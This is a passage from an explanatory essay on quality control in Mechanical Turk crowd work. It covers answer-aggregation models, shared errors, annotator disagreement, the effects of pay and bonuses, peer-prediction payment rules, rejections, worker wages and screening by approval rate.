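In this formula, π<sub>k</sub> is the overall frequency of k, y<sub>1</sub> is the first worker's response, and θ<sub>1</sub> is her confusion matrix. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities, which become the new provisional answers. The method then recalculates the matrices from these answers. On this second pass, Dan's estimated accuracy drops from 26% to about 14%. The method repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Given enough pairs, the final estimate is close to the true 10%.

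If the four ordinary workers split two against two on a pair and Dan says "different", a simple vote gives "different" by three to two. But Dan says "different" nine times as often when the photographs show the same person as when they don't, and the other four answers cancel out. The method therefore gives 90% confidence that the photographs show the same person.

Dan has become the most informative worker in the group. If the requester counts his vote like the others, her answers are right 83.5% of the time. If she discards his work and breaks ties at random, that rises to 89.6%. If she keeps his work and the method has learned his habit, it reaches 95.7%.

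A worker who clicks at random is less useful than Dan. If he answers "same" 90% of the time whatever the photographs show, the two rows of his matrix are identical. His answers then multiply the probability of every possibility by the same amount, which doesn't change the result, so nobody has to identify and ban him.

The method needs most of the other workers to be roughly right. If four of the five had mixed up the buttons, the first majority vote would be mostly wrong, and the method would classify the one careful worker as the one whose answers were reversed. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) makes the same point about workers who give wrong answers on purpose, though it found no sign of such workers in its data.

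Passonneau and Carpenter also show how the method can overturn a majority even when every worker is trying. In their example, a word has a rare meaning, which accounts for 20% of its uses, and a common one, which accounts for 80%. Two weaker workers choose the rare meaning, and a stronger one chooses the common meaning. The weaker workers choose the rare meaning wrongly in 40% and 30% of cases, so the method gives their votes little weight and gives the common meaning a probability of 89%. Even if both meanings were equally frequent, the common meaning's probability would be 66%.

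The researchers tested the method by having 228 workers choose dictionary meanings for 45 words, in about 1,000 sentences per word. Most sentences received 20 to 25 answers. For 42 of the words, the method gave its chosen meaning a probability above 99% in at least 80% of the sentences. Each final label cost 33 cents, compared with 70 cents for a label from a trained student, and the researchers found no evidence that a student's answer carried more information than a worker's. But they had admitted only experienced workers with very high approval rates, so the result may not apply to the workforce as a whole.

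A requester who already has the right answers to some tasks (gold questions) can check each worker's answers against them instead of guessing how reliable the worker is. Snow and colleagues did this for two of their tasks. It raised accuracy over simple voting by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they put events in order.

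### Choosing a method

In *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) objected that existing methods misjudged workers by treating every kind of mistake alike. A worker who grades every website a step too harshly may get fewer answers right than one who grades at random, but a requester can correct the harsh grades by moving them up a step and can recover nothing from the random ones. They separated the recoverable part of a worker's mistakes, which they call bias, from the unrecoverable part, which they call error, and scored workers on error. On their account, a requester who dismissed people for low accuracy could lose some of her most useful workers.

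In 2017, Zheng and colleagues tested 17 methods for combining answers on five sets of real crowd data. None was consistently best, and a method that did well on one set could do badly on another. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018), a survey of the field, concludes from these experiments that the original method, from 1979, holds up fairly well. Many later methods improved on it for particular kinds of data, but none was a general replacement.

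An example from Zheng and colleagues shows how these methods can improve on a simple majority vote. Three workers compare four product listings, two for the same iPad and two for the same iPhone, and say which pairs match. On the iPhone pair, two workers wrongly say no and one correctly says yes, so a majority vote gets it wrong. On the iPad pair, the vote is tied. But the worker who was right about the iPhones agrees with the majority more often than the others do on the remaining pairs, so one of the 17 methods gives her answers more weight and gets every pair right.

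The method treated the worker as reliable because she usually agreed with the others. It had no other information about who was reliable. This is reasonable as long as workers who agree mostly do so because they are right.

Requesters also have to decide which questions should get extra answers. Sheng and colleagues tested several policies on 12 standard datasets, adding artificial mistakes to the labels. When labels were right only 60% of the time, the obvious policy of buying more answers for the questions on which workers disagreed most eventually did worse than spreading the extra answers evenly. Most of the budget went to a small set of questions that stayed divided however many answers came in, while questions on which the first few workers had all made the same mistake got no further answers.

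A better policy chose which questions needed more votes by estimating how likely the current majority was to be wrong, given how few votes there were, and by checking whether a program trained on the labels so far was uncertain about the answer. Programs trained on the resulting labels averaged 79.5% accuracy, against 73.7% when the votes were spread evenly. Checking the program's uncertainty helped because it added evidence from outside the vote. However, the tests used artificial mistakes that were independent of one another, and Sheng and colleagues expected real workers' mistakes to be correlated.

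### When everyone makes the same mistake

The arithmetic depends heavily on workers making their errors independently. Suppose that one question in ten misleads every worker, perhaps because the wording is confusing or the obvious answer is wrong. If workers are still right 80% of the time overall, they must be right 88.9% of the time on the other nine questions. A requester who checked workers one at a time would see no difference between this case and one where their errors were independent.

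Five votes raise accuracy on those nine questions to 98.8% but do not raise it on the tenth. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 98.8%, or about 89%, compared with 94.2% when mistakes are independent. More votes bring it closer to 90% but cannot raise it above that.

The effect on a chain of steps is worse. If one step in ten is misleading in this way, a 20-step job succeeds about 10% of the time with five votes per step. Unlimited votes raise that only to 12%, the probability that none of the steps is misleading. When errors were independent, 15 votes per step were enough for a 92% success rate.

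The Dawid–Skene method doesn't solve this problem. It assumes that workers err independently once the true answer is fixed, so, like AutoMan, it assigns high confidence to a mistake that everyone shares. If a sixth worker answers correctly, the method counts her answer as a mistake and slightly lowers its estimate of her accuracy. The 99% confidence that Passonneau and Carpenter report also depends on this assumption. They point out that allowing for the difficulty of individual sentences would have been more realistic and would have made their estimates of workers' accuracy less certain.

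Some later methods give each question a difficulty. Zheng and colleagues describe one in which a worker of quality q answers a question of easiness d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−dq</sup>). For any worker better than chance, this probability falls towards one half as d approaches zero, but never goes below it. The formula can therefore represent questions so hard that good workers can only guess, but not questions that most good workers get wrong.

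It is harder to say how common misleading questions were on Mechanical Turk, and the 10% above is only an illustration. Snow and colleagues' figures offer a hint. When ten workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, their combined answers were right only 89.7% of the time. Ten independent workers who were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions. The lower figure would fit workers who were right about 70% of the time and erred independently, or better workers who shared some of their mistakes. Errors in the answer key may also explain part of the shortfall, since experts disagreed with one another on 4% to 9% of the sentences.

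Passonneau and Carpenter describe another annotation project, in which people marked the names in a collection of texts. They tended to miss the same hard names, so they agreed with one another more often than their accuracy justified. A bias that most people share can have the same effect, since it affects most of a panel however many people are on it. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis on using crowd workers to check facts, found that their judgements often matched those of experts, but that cognitive biases caused some of their errors.

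Workers could also influence one another directly, although most methods for combining answers assume that they never communicate. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) drew on interviews, fieldwork, surveys and data from four crowd-work platforms, including Mechanical Turk, and found that workers often did communicate. Workers helped one another with the paperwork surrounding the tasks, told one another about well-paid tasks and trustworthy requesters, and kept one another company as office colleagues do. According to Gray and colleagues, they did this to meet needs that the platforms had left unmet.

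In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) then tried to map connections between workers across all of Mechanical Turk. They posted a task in which workers reported whom they communicated with, and more than 10,000 took part. According to *The Collaboration and Communication Networks Within the Crowd*, a summary of a talk on both studies, a large percentage of the workers appeared to be independent, while the rest formed a substantial network.

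This shows that workers talked, but it doesn't show that they copied answers. A tip that a requester pays promptly does not harm a vote, though it could mean that the five people who answer a question heard about it in the same place. A tip about what the requester "really wants" could lead them all to the same misreading. Communication could also improve the work. Passonneau and Carpenter discussed the design of their word-meaning task with workers on a message board called Turker Nation before they launched it. Amazon's system made sure that the answers to a task came from different accounts, but Snow and colleagues point out that one person could break the rules and use several, so five votes might come from fewer than five people.

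Asking more people of the same kind does little to correct mistakes they share. It can help more to vary the question, the instructions or the kind of person who answers. Snow and colleagues found a possible example when they trained a simple program to recognise emotions in headlines, once with a single expert's ratings and once with a single set of ratings contributed by several workers. The program trained on the workers' answers did better for five of the seven ratings, even though each worker was less accurate than an expert. They suggested that every rater has a bias, which affects the whole set when one expert supplies it but partly cancels out when several workers do. The program performed poorly in either case, so the result is only suggestive.

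### When disagreement is the answer

Unlike the questions discussed so far, some have no single right answer, so workers can disagree without any of them being wrong. AutoMan's badly worded question about spoiled apples was an example.

A requester can get some idea of which kind of question she has by comparing the split with the workers' usual accuracy. If 20 workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, ten or fewer of them will be right on only about one question in 400. An even split among such workers therefore suggests that the question is unusual. It may be so hard that they are guessing, or it may have two defensible answers. The requester can't tell which from the votes alone, but she might be able to if she asks a few workers to explain their choice.

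WordNet, the dictionary used in Passonneau and Carpenter's task, had separate entries for "meet" in the sense of filling a want or need and in the sense of satisfying a condition. In 19% of the sentences with this verb, the trained student chose the first and the largest group of workers chose the second. The next version of WordNet dropped the second entry. There was a similar disagreement over the noun "date", but there the dropped entry was the one the students had preferred. In both cases, a method that attributed the disagreement to carelessness would have been wrong, because careful readers couldn't apply the dictionary's distinction consistently.

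The computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty have argued that disagreement among annotators is normal and often carries information about the material, and that the idea of one correct label for each example is a myth. The headline task supports them up to a point. Even the experts' ratings of surprise had a correlation of only 0.46 with one another, compared with 0.76 for their ratings of how positive or negative a headline was. It is hard to see what would make one expert's rating of surprise correct and another's mistaken. The average is a reasonable summary of how readers reacted, but it doesn't show whether everyone was mildly surprised or half of them were astonished.

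When workers disagree about a label, keeping all their answers is sometimes more useful than keeping only the majority's. Sheng and colleagues compared two ways of training a program on repeated labels. One used only the majority answer, and the other used every answer, weighted by its share of the votes. When labels were right 60% of the time, using every answer did at least as well as using the majority, and usually better. When labels were right 80% of the time, it had no advantage. The mistakes were simulated and the questions had definite answers, so the case for keeping every answer should be stronger when people actually hold different views.

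Efforts to remove bad workers can also remove real minority answers. One common way to find bad workers is to look for people who seldom agree with everyone else. If a question has a real minority answer, the people who give it will have low agreement scores, and a filter based on those scores can't distinguish them from people who aren't paying attention. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels in the data.

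## How pay and rejection shape the work

Mechanical Turk workers partly chose how accurate to be, though the methods for combining answers take each worker's accuracy as given. A worker could read a web page before rating it or click a rating after ten seconds, and a requester who saw only the rating often couldn't tell which she had done. This is the principal–agent problem that Ought set aside when it assumed H was well motivated. Requesters could influence the worker's choice through pay and the threat of rejection.

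### What careless work paid

Suppose a task pays 10 cents. A careful worker needs 60 seconds for it, and requesters reject 2% of her answers, since careful people make mistakes too. She finishes 60 tasks an hour and earns 60 × $0.10 × 0.98, or $5.88. A careless worker needs only 20 seconds and finishes 180 tasks an hour. His earnings depend on how often requesters catch him:

| Share of careless answers rejected | Careless worker's hourly earnings |
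|---|---|
| 5% | $17.10 |
| 30% | $12.60 |
| 67% | $5.94 |
| 80% | $3.60 |

A careless worker earns more than a careful one until requesters reject about two-thirds of his answers. Raising the reward doesn't change this. Doubling it to 20 cents a task doubles both workers' earnings, so the careless one still earns more.

A requester with gold questions might catch two-thirds of careless answers, but one who wanted opinions about Wikipedia articles, as Kittur and colleagues did, had no right answers to check against. Checking also took time or money, and Kamar and Horvitz (2012) add in *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* that a requester might not know the task well enough to judge the work.

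A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which many requesters used to decide who could take their tasks. If each rejection costs the worker 13 cents in lost future work, careful work pays better in the 30% case. In the 5% case, each rejection would have to cost $1.44. Even a small loss of future work from a damaged reputation could therefore keep a worker honest, if requesters caught a reasonable share of bad work.

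Some evidence suggests that workers responded to this threat. Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012), in *Crowd IQ*, gave workers questions from a standard IQ test and found that they did better when wrong answers could damage their reputations. Paying too much or too little hurt performance. Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, compared volunteers with paid workers on a difficult task and found that requesters could use the payment scheme to trade quality for speed.

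The hourly calculation shows what a worker who cared only about money would do, so it leaves out conscience, pride and boredom. The experiments on pay give some idea of how many workers cared only about money.

### Whether more pay bought better work

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) had workers sort sets of images for 1, 5 or 10 cents a set. The advertised rate was 1 cent for everyone, and any extra came as a bonus, so the higher rates could not attract a different kind of worker. Workers who were paid more per set sorted more sets but did not sort them any better.

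The researchers suspected that workers based their idea of a fair wage on what they were paid. Afterwards, those paid 1 cent thought they should have received 5, those paid 5 cents thought 8, and those paid 10 cents thought 13. Each group felt underpaid by 3 or 4 cents, so the better-paid workers had no more reason to feel grateful than the others.

Vaughan reports that in a second experiment, with word puzzles, the quality of work depended more on how much workers enjoyed such puzzles than on the pay rate. Workers did better work for less money under a quota, which paid for complete puzzles, than under a piece rate, which paid for each word they found.

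Money had a much clearer effect on a task with no hidden quality at all. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, paid 9,861 workers $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. A program counted one point for each pair of presses. The researchers divided the workers at random among 18 versions of the instructions, which differed mainly in a single paragraph about what, if anything, the worker would get for a high score. These were some of the results:

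| What the worker was offered on top of $1 | Average points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| An unexpected 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, given to the Red Cross | 1,907 |
| 10 cents per 100 points, given to the Red Cross | 1,918 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

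With more than 500 workers in each group, a difference of about 85 points is statistically significant. Even a small bonus tied to the score produced most of the gain. A bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, worth about 2 cents in total, raised output by 24%. Raising the rate from 1 cent to 10 cents per 100 points increased output by only another 7%, while the average bonus rose from about 20 cents to more than $2. *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* reports a later experiment in which performance pay also strongly increased the quantity of work, with no difference between high and low rates.

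DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results. The tiny bonus didn't put workers off, though the experts on average expected it to, as insultingly small payments had in some earlier research. The experts were right that messages without money would help. Telling workers how well others had done, promising to show them their rank, or stressing that the task mattered added between 200 and 300 points, though each added less than the tiny bonus did.

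Workers who knew that their score would not affect their pay still averaged 70% as many points as the highest-scoring group. Some may have feared rejection despite a promise that no work would be rejected. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a workforce that did as little as possible. About 20% of this group scored below 1,000 points, compared with less than 8% of those on any piece rate, so a minority accounted for much of the shortfall.

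### When a bonus improves quality

Proofreading is closer to the work most requesters wanted, because a worker can submit a list of mistakes without having read the whole text. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) had 1,000 workers each proofread one article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. The base pay was 50 cents. After accepting the task, some workers learned they would get another $1 if they found 75% of the mistakes other workers found. Others learned they would get the $1 regardless, and the rest heard nothing about extra money.

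Both kinds of extra pay led workers to find 1.3 more mistakes on average. The bonus that workers had to earn was cheaper, averaging 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

The researchers also told some workers in each group that they would get their base pay if they found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5, apparently because they no longer feared rejection and so worked less hard. A flat payment on Mechanical Turk therefore partly rewarded quality, even when the requester stated no standards.

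Ho and colleagues turned this into a small model. A worker chooses the quality q that gives her the highest value of

U(q) = p · P(base | q) + b · P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is her cost of working at quality q. The two probabilities are her guesses about whether work of that quality will earn each payment. The guarantee makes P(base | q) equal to 1 for almost any quality, which removes one of her reasons to be careful. Higher base pay increases what she would lose from a rejection, which is why unconditional money could improve the work.

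That seems to contradict Mason and Watts, though the tasks differed. One possible reason for the conflict is that Mason and Watts let workers do as many sets of images as they liked, so a higher rate made it more worthwhile to hurry on to the next set, as in the hourly calculation above. Ho and colleagues let each worker do the task only once, so a worker who hurried only gained time for other requesters' tasks, whose pay had not changed.

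Further experiments varied the bonus. Offering 5 cents for finding 75% of the mistakes had no effect, while each extra $1 of bonus was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Thresholds of 25% and 75% worked about equally well, but a threshold of 100% did not clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers found 1.9 more mistakes when told to find "25% of the mistakes others find" than when told to find five, although the two targets are almost the same for a text with 20 mistakes. Workers didn't know how many mistakes there were, so they may have aimed high to be safe.

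These gains were modest, and some comparisons only just reached statistical significance. But a bonus also helped in a different task, where workers judged whether the two pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical.

The bonus did not help with two other tasks. Workers copying out handwriting got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. Workers transcribing short recordings of people with heavy accents got only 75.4% of the words right, but offering $1 for better transcripts made no clear difference. Those who spent longer on the recordings did no better either, whereas proofreaders found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent.

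Ho and colleagues call a task "effort-responsive" if people do it better when they try harder. Proofreading is effort-responsive, but recognising words spoken in a strong accent mostly isn't, because listening again rarely helps. The researchers advise requesters to run a small trial at a fixed price first and see whether the slower workers do better. Likewise, if a step in an argument is beyond a worker, a bonus will not help them get it right.

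This helps to explain why most of the incentives in an earlier experiment had little effect on accuracy. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social and financial schemes on a task in which workers answered questions about a website's content. The financial bonuses were only 3 cents on top of 30, which may have been too small to motivate extra effort. Workers did best when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. With 14 schemes, one might beat the control group by luck, so this result is weaker evidence than if that scheme had been tested alone.

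### Telling workers what the work is for

Splitting a job into small pieces often hides its purpose from the people who do it. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) measured how this affects workers. They hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to mark points on medical images, without telling them it was an experiment. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9, and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could stop whenever they liked.

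One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that they were helping cancer researchers find tumour cells. A second group got the same instructions but heard only about "objects of interest". A third group got the second group's instructions and was also told that the researchers would throw their work away.

Among workers who knew the purpose of the task, 80.6% marked at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those given no purpose and 72.3% of those whose work would be discarded. Workers who knew the purpose were also about 23% more likely to mark five or more images, but they were not noticeably more accurate. Workers whose labels would be discarded marked about as many images as those given no purpose but found roughly 7% fewer of the cells.

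Knowing the purpose made people work longer, and knowing that the work was pointless made them careless. Workers who weren't told the purpose were in the position of Ought's H, and they were about as accurate as those who believed they were fighting cancer. For this task, at least, leaving out the context reduced the amount of work people did more than its quality. The wage differences were small. Workers who knew the purpose accepted an average of $1.34 an hour, 6 cents less than those who didn't and 14 cents less than those whose work was being thrown away.

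Vaughan mentions a similar result from an experiment that told some workers they were helping a non-profit health organisation and others that they were working for a drug manufacturer. This method relied on workers believing the requester, and they had no way of checking whether the cells were really tumours.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

To pay a bonus for quality, a requester needs a way to measure quality. If she doesn't know the right answers, she can compare workers' answers and pay the bonus to those who agree, but workers can agree without doing the task.

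Suppose a requester wants to find websites unsuitable for children. One site in 20 is unsuitable, and a worker who checks carefully is right 90% of the time, whether or not the site is suitable. The requester pays 10 cents each time a worker's answer matches another worker's. Two careful workers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so careful work earns 8.2 cents a site. If everybody answers "suitable" without looking, they always match and earn 10 cents a site.

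The scheme can give an honest worker a reason to lie even when everyone else is honest. Unsuitable sites are so rare that a worker who thinks she has found one is probably wrong, and the chance that another careful worker will answer "unsuitable" is only 36%. She can therefore expect to earn more by answering "suitable".

Peer prediction payment rules are designed to remove these incentives. Under one such rule, the score is the percentage of the time two workers agree about the same site, minus the percentage of the time their answers about different sites match. If everyone always answers "suitable", both figures are 100% and the score is zero. Careful workers call 14% of sites unsuitable, so their answers about different sites match 75.9% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). They agree about the same site 82% of the time, so they score about 6 percentage points. A worker who always says "suitable"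 while the others are careful scores zero (86 − 86), as does a worker who tosses a coin. The requester pays in proportion to the score, plus a fixed amount so that nobody owes money.

For yes-or-no questions, theorists have proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium pays workers more. In an equilibrium, no worker can gain by changing what she does while the others keep doing the same. The proof assumes that each worker does several tasks, that the tasks look alike until she examines them, that workers' errors are independent and that the pay is worth the effort. When there are more than two possible answers, seeing one answer must also make a worker expect fewer of her peers to give each of the others. Star ratings break this condition, because a worker who thinks a film deserves four stars has reason to expect more fives as well.

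The assumption that tasks look alike is the weakest point. Suppose workers agree to answer "unsuitable" whenever a site's address begins with a letter from A to M, and "suitable" otherwise. If half of the addresses fall in each group, their answers always match on the same site and match half the time on different sites. That gives them a score of 50 points, about eight times the score for honest work, without opening a page. Workers who shared a forum could have arranged something like this, although a requester would probably notice that they were marking half of her sites unsuitable.

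Another rule, described in Vaughan's survey, pays more for matching on rare answers. If a fraction f of all answers are "unsuitable", two workers who both give that answer each receive a payment proportional to 1/f. In the website example, a match on "unsuitable" pays about 7.1 units and a match on "suitable" about 1.2. A worker who thinks a site is unsuitable now expects 2.6 units for saying so and 0.7 for hiding it. Honest reporting is again an equilibrium, given some assumptions about what workers believe.

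Faltings, Jurca and colleagues (2014) tested a rule of this type, called peer truth serum, as a bonus scheme in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*. The bonus corrected biases that most workers shared and raised accuracy by as much as 80%, though the typical improvement was smaller.

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that needs only one question. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and also estimates what share of other people will give each answer. The score for choosing answer k is

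log(x<sub>k</sub> / y<sub>k</sub>)

where x<sub>k</sub> is the share of people who chose k and y<sub>k</sub> is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for k. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If 30% of workers call a website unsuitable and the average prediction was 20%, those workers score log(1.5), or about 0.41. The other 70%, whose answer was less common than people predicted, score log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13.

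The method relies on people who hold an opinion tending to think it more common than other people do. Someone who finds a site unsuitable can take her own reaction as evidence that others will too. She therefore thinks the average prediction for her answer is probably too low, and expects the answer to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score for the answers. His proof assumes a very large number of respondents who start from the same beliefs and update them rationally, using only their own opinions as evidence.

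Few workers would have recognised these formulas, so it matters how people behave when paid by them. Experiments have had mixed results. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, telling workers about a payment based on Bayesian truth serum was one of the schemes that improved accuracy, but the workers may have taken more care simply because they were thinking about other people's answers. Ray Weaver and Prelec reported in 2013 that people paid by the method were less likely to claim that they recognised made-up brand names and scientific terms, which is a good test because the researchers knew those claims were false.

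Vaughan notes that when Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction on real workers in 2014, the workers coordinated on incorrect reports. They played a repeated game in which they could see how their choices paid off, and many learned to give matching but uninformative answers. In a version without peer prediction, most players told the truth. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the payment rule wasn't needed to overcome laziness, and it gave people a reason to look for a trick. It would be more useful in tasks where an honest answer takes work.

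### What a rejection cost the worker

Workers had their own reasons to distrust payment that depended on agreeing with other workers. Björn Hartmann, a computer scientist, posted a task that asked workers about their biggest problems, and *Crowdsourcers respond to Crowdsourcing* (2010) reproduces the replies. One worker avoided tasks that used agreement to decide the right answer, because "the 'crowd' isn't always well informed". When a question misleads most workers, a worker who answers it correctly loses her pay.

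Another worker had an approval rate of 98% until a requester rejected 40 of his tasks by mistake. The requester tried to undo the rejections, but the system didn't allow it, and Amazon's support staff told the worker that they could do nothing. His rate fell to 80%, which shut him out of many tasks. If the 40 rejections were all for new tasks, he must have done about 180 before. To get back to 98%, he would have needed nearly 2,000 more tasks with no rejections.

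One bad requester could harm a new worker far more than the loss of a few cents would, so the threat of rejection was strong. But the threat encourages care only if careful work is less likely to be rejected. If a requester rejects 30% of answers at random, the careful worker in the earlier example earns $4.20 an hour and the careless one $12.60. Both can escape the rejections only by avoiding that requester.

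Requesters could see a worker's approval rate, but Amazon gave workers no official rating to help them avoid bad requesters. *Being A Turker*, by Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues, describes how Irani asked workers to contribute to a "Turkers' Bill of Rights". In the 67 replies, workers complained repeatedly about unfair rejection, slow payment, low wages and requesters who didn't respond. Irani and Six Silberman then built Turkopticon, a browser add-on that let workers rate requesters and see one another's ratings while they looked for tasks.

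In 2020 Kauffman became an organiser with the advocacy group that grew out of Turkopticon. She lists mass rejections of finished work among the problems the group dealt with. Workers also lost their accounts because of faulty algorithms, or because a relative in the same house used the same internet connection. A worker could therefore lose her income for reasons unrelated to her answers, and no rule set by a requester could prevent it. Organisers met Amazon's staff to report such problems and suggest solutions.

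Martin and colleagues spent seven months and more than 200 hours reading what workers wrote to one another on the Turker Nation forum. Some researchers had doubted that anyone would do the work mainly for such low pay, and one study had dismissed workers' claims that they did as an attempt to sound respectable. On the forum, where nobody was answering a researcher's questions, money dominated the discussion. One worker wrote, "I do it for the cash", though she also said that she found some tasks fun and had learned a great deal from them. Another objected to the idea of working for fun, saying it encouraged requesters to pay badly.

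Members of the Turker Nation forum behaved like people running small businesses. They set daily targets, compared annual earnings and warned one another about requesters who didn't pay. One had a full-time job connected with the housing market, where falling business had led to pay cuts, and did tasks in quiet periods with the boss's permission. The forum's members were mostly American. People who post on a work forum are probably also more committed than average, so the study describes serious workers best. Those workers also mattered most to requesters. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that the most active 20% of workers did 80% of the tasks.

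### How much workers earned

The highest annual earnings Martin and colleagues saw on the forum were about $15,000, close to full-time pay at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Others reported as little as $50. These totals can't be converted to hourly wages because nobody knew how many hours these people had worked.

In 2018, Kotaro Hara and colleagues measured working hours directly, using a browser add-on's records of 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25. But researchers at CloudResearch, a company that helped academics recruit Mechanical Turk workers, reported that the typical worker in 2019 earned around $7 an hour and spent five to eight hours a week on the platform. They also reported that only about 7% of workers regarded it as something like a full-time job.

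Much of the gap depends on which minutes count as work. Hara and colleagues included time spent looking for tasks, doing tasks that requesters rejected and starting tasks that workers never submitted. A worker who gets 60 cents for a five-minute survey earns $7.20 an hour if only the survey counts. If she also spends three minutes finding each survey, she earns $4.50 an hour, and if requesters then reject one survey in ten, she earns $4.05. A worker who estimates her own wage may well think of the $7.20.

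The two groups of workers also differed by country, since CloudResearch surveyed people in the United States and many of the add-on's users were in India. In a later analysis, Hara and colleagues estimated that American workers earned an average of $3.01 an hour and Indian workers $1.41. Pay also depended on the task and the requester. The average requester in the 2018 study paid more than $11 an hour, but requesters who paid little posted far more of the work. A worker who did mostly academic surveys and knew which requesters to avoid could earn several times as much as one who took whatever was listed.

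Both estimates can therefore be right about what they measure. For someone who depended on the platform, the lower one is more relevant, because unpaid searching took hours she could have spent on other work. CloudResearch had a commercial interest in showing that the platform treated people decently, though that doesn't make its surveys wrong. The American workers it surveyed said they trusted requesters more than they trusted employers elsewhere.

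Workers were legally contractors, so minimum wage laws did not apply to them, but guidelines for academic requesters recommended paying at least the federal minimum. Vaughan suggests that requesters set the price by timing a few colleagues or a small test batch. Kauffman writes that a handful of institutions adopted fair-pay guidelines, but that the work was typically underpaid.

Many of the people who now do this kind of work for AI companies are paid by the hour instead of by the task. In 2025 AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of these workers relied on public assistance. The survey is small, and both organisations campaign for such workers, but the wage is well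 above any typical figure for Mechanical Turk.

Unpaid waiting lowered Mechanical Turk workers' effective hourly pay. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter waited more than eight hours, and only 30% got paid for waiting. A worker with the median wage and hours who waited eight hours a week without pay effectively earned $11.76 an hour.

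Workers paid by the hour aren't directly rewarded for rushing, but many have a target time for each task. More than half of those with a target said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

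## How workers were screened, and what got through

Pay and the threat of rejection influenced people who had already taken a task, but requesters also tried to control who could take one. Amazon let them set conditions on a worker's record and location, and many added their own tests. Each filter measured something slightly different from what requesters wanted to know, which was whether a particular person would do a particular task carefully.

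### Approval rates and task counts

Requesters usually required workers to have an approval rate of at least 95%, and often at least 100 approved tasks. The rate was informative only if earlier requesters had checked the work they approved. If they rejected only one careless answer in 20, a worker whose answers were all careless would have a 95% approval rate and qualify.

Many requesters had little reason to reject work. Approving a bad answer cost a few cents, while a rejected worker might complain or post a bad review on Turkopticon. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that academic norms generally required researchers to pay everyone who finished a study. An account that produced poor answers could therefore keep a good record. *A panel for lemons* (2019), which drew on 1,875 workers, links this leniency to a less informative reputation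 system.

By 2019 almost every worker had an approval rate of at least 95%, so requiring that rate excluded hardly anyone. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* reports that in 2024 a sample with this requirement was practically no better than one without it, and that both were fairly poor. It calls the old advice to require a 95% rate obsolete.

A stricter threshold could still help. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, gave two language tasks to 15 groups of about 15 American workers each. The groups differed in approval rate and number of approved tasks. Workers marked every mention of two people or things in a 244-word document in one task, and rated how positive or negative ten pieces of text were in the other. Those with approval rates below 99% did badly at both, and fewer than a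 quarter of them reached an acceptable score on the document task.

The number of approved tasks was a weaker guide. Among workers with approval rates of 99% or more, those with longer records did better on the document. But more people in the better groups had opened the task and returned it unfinished, so some who would have done badly had probably dropped out. On the rating task, workers with the shortest and longest records did better than those in between. Both patterns are uncertain because each group had so few people.

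Requesters relied on task counts to screen workers. A threshold of 5,000 approved tasks was common, and Amazon's blog used that figure in three posts and 10,000 in a fourth. Workers advised newcomers to build up their count first and worry about money later. Kummerfeld uses the term "qualification labour" for the poorly paid work someone had to do before better-paying requesters would accept her.

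Workers on Reddit reported taking between a month and a year to reach 5,000 tasks, with a median of 2.25 months. Kummerfeld's summary describes this as full-time effort, but the calculation assumes 20 hours a week, which comes to about 195 hours, or about five full-time weeks. The estimate is rough because it depends on a few forum threads. At the median wage Kummerfeld cites, $2.54 an hour, those hours would have earned about $495, compared with $1,414 at the federal minimum wage. A requester who paid fairly but demanded 5,000 approved tasks was in effect requiring people to first work for somebody else at low pay.

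Kummerfeld recommends dropping the minimum task count or finding the lowest one that works for each task. Relying on the approval rate instead also has a drawback, because a 99% minimum allows only one rejection per 100 tasks. The man whose approval rate fell 18 points after 40 mistaken rejections would have failed this filter however carefully he worked.

### Masters, entry tests and attention checks

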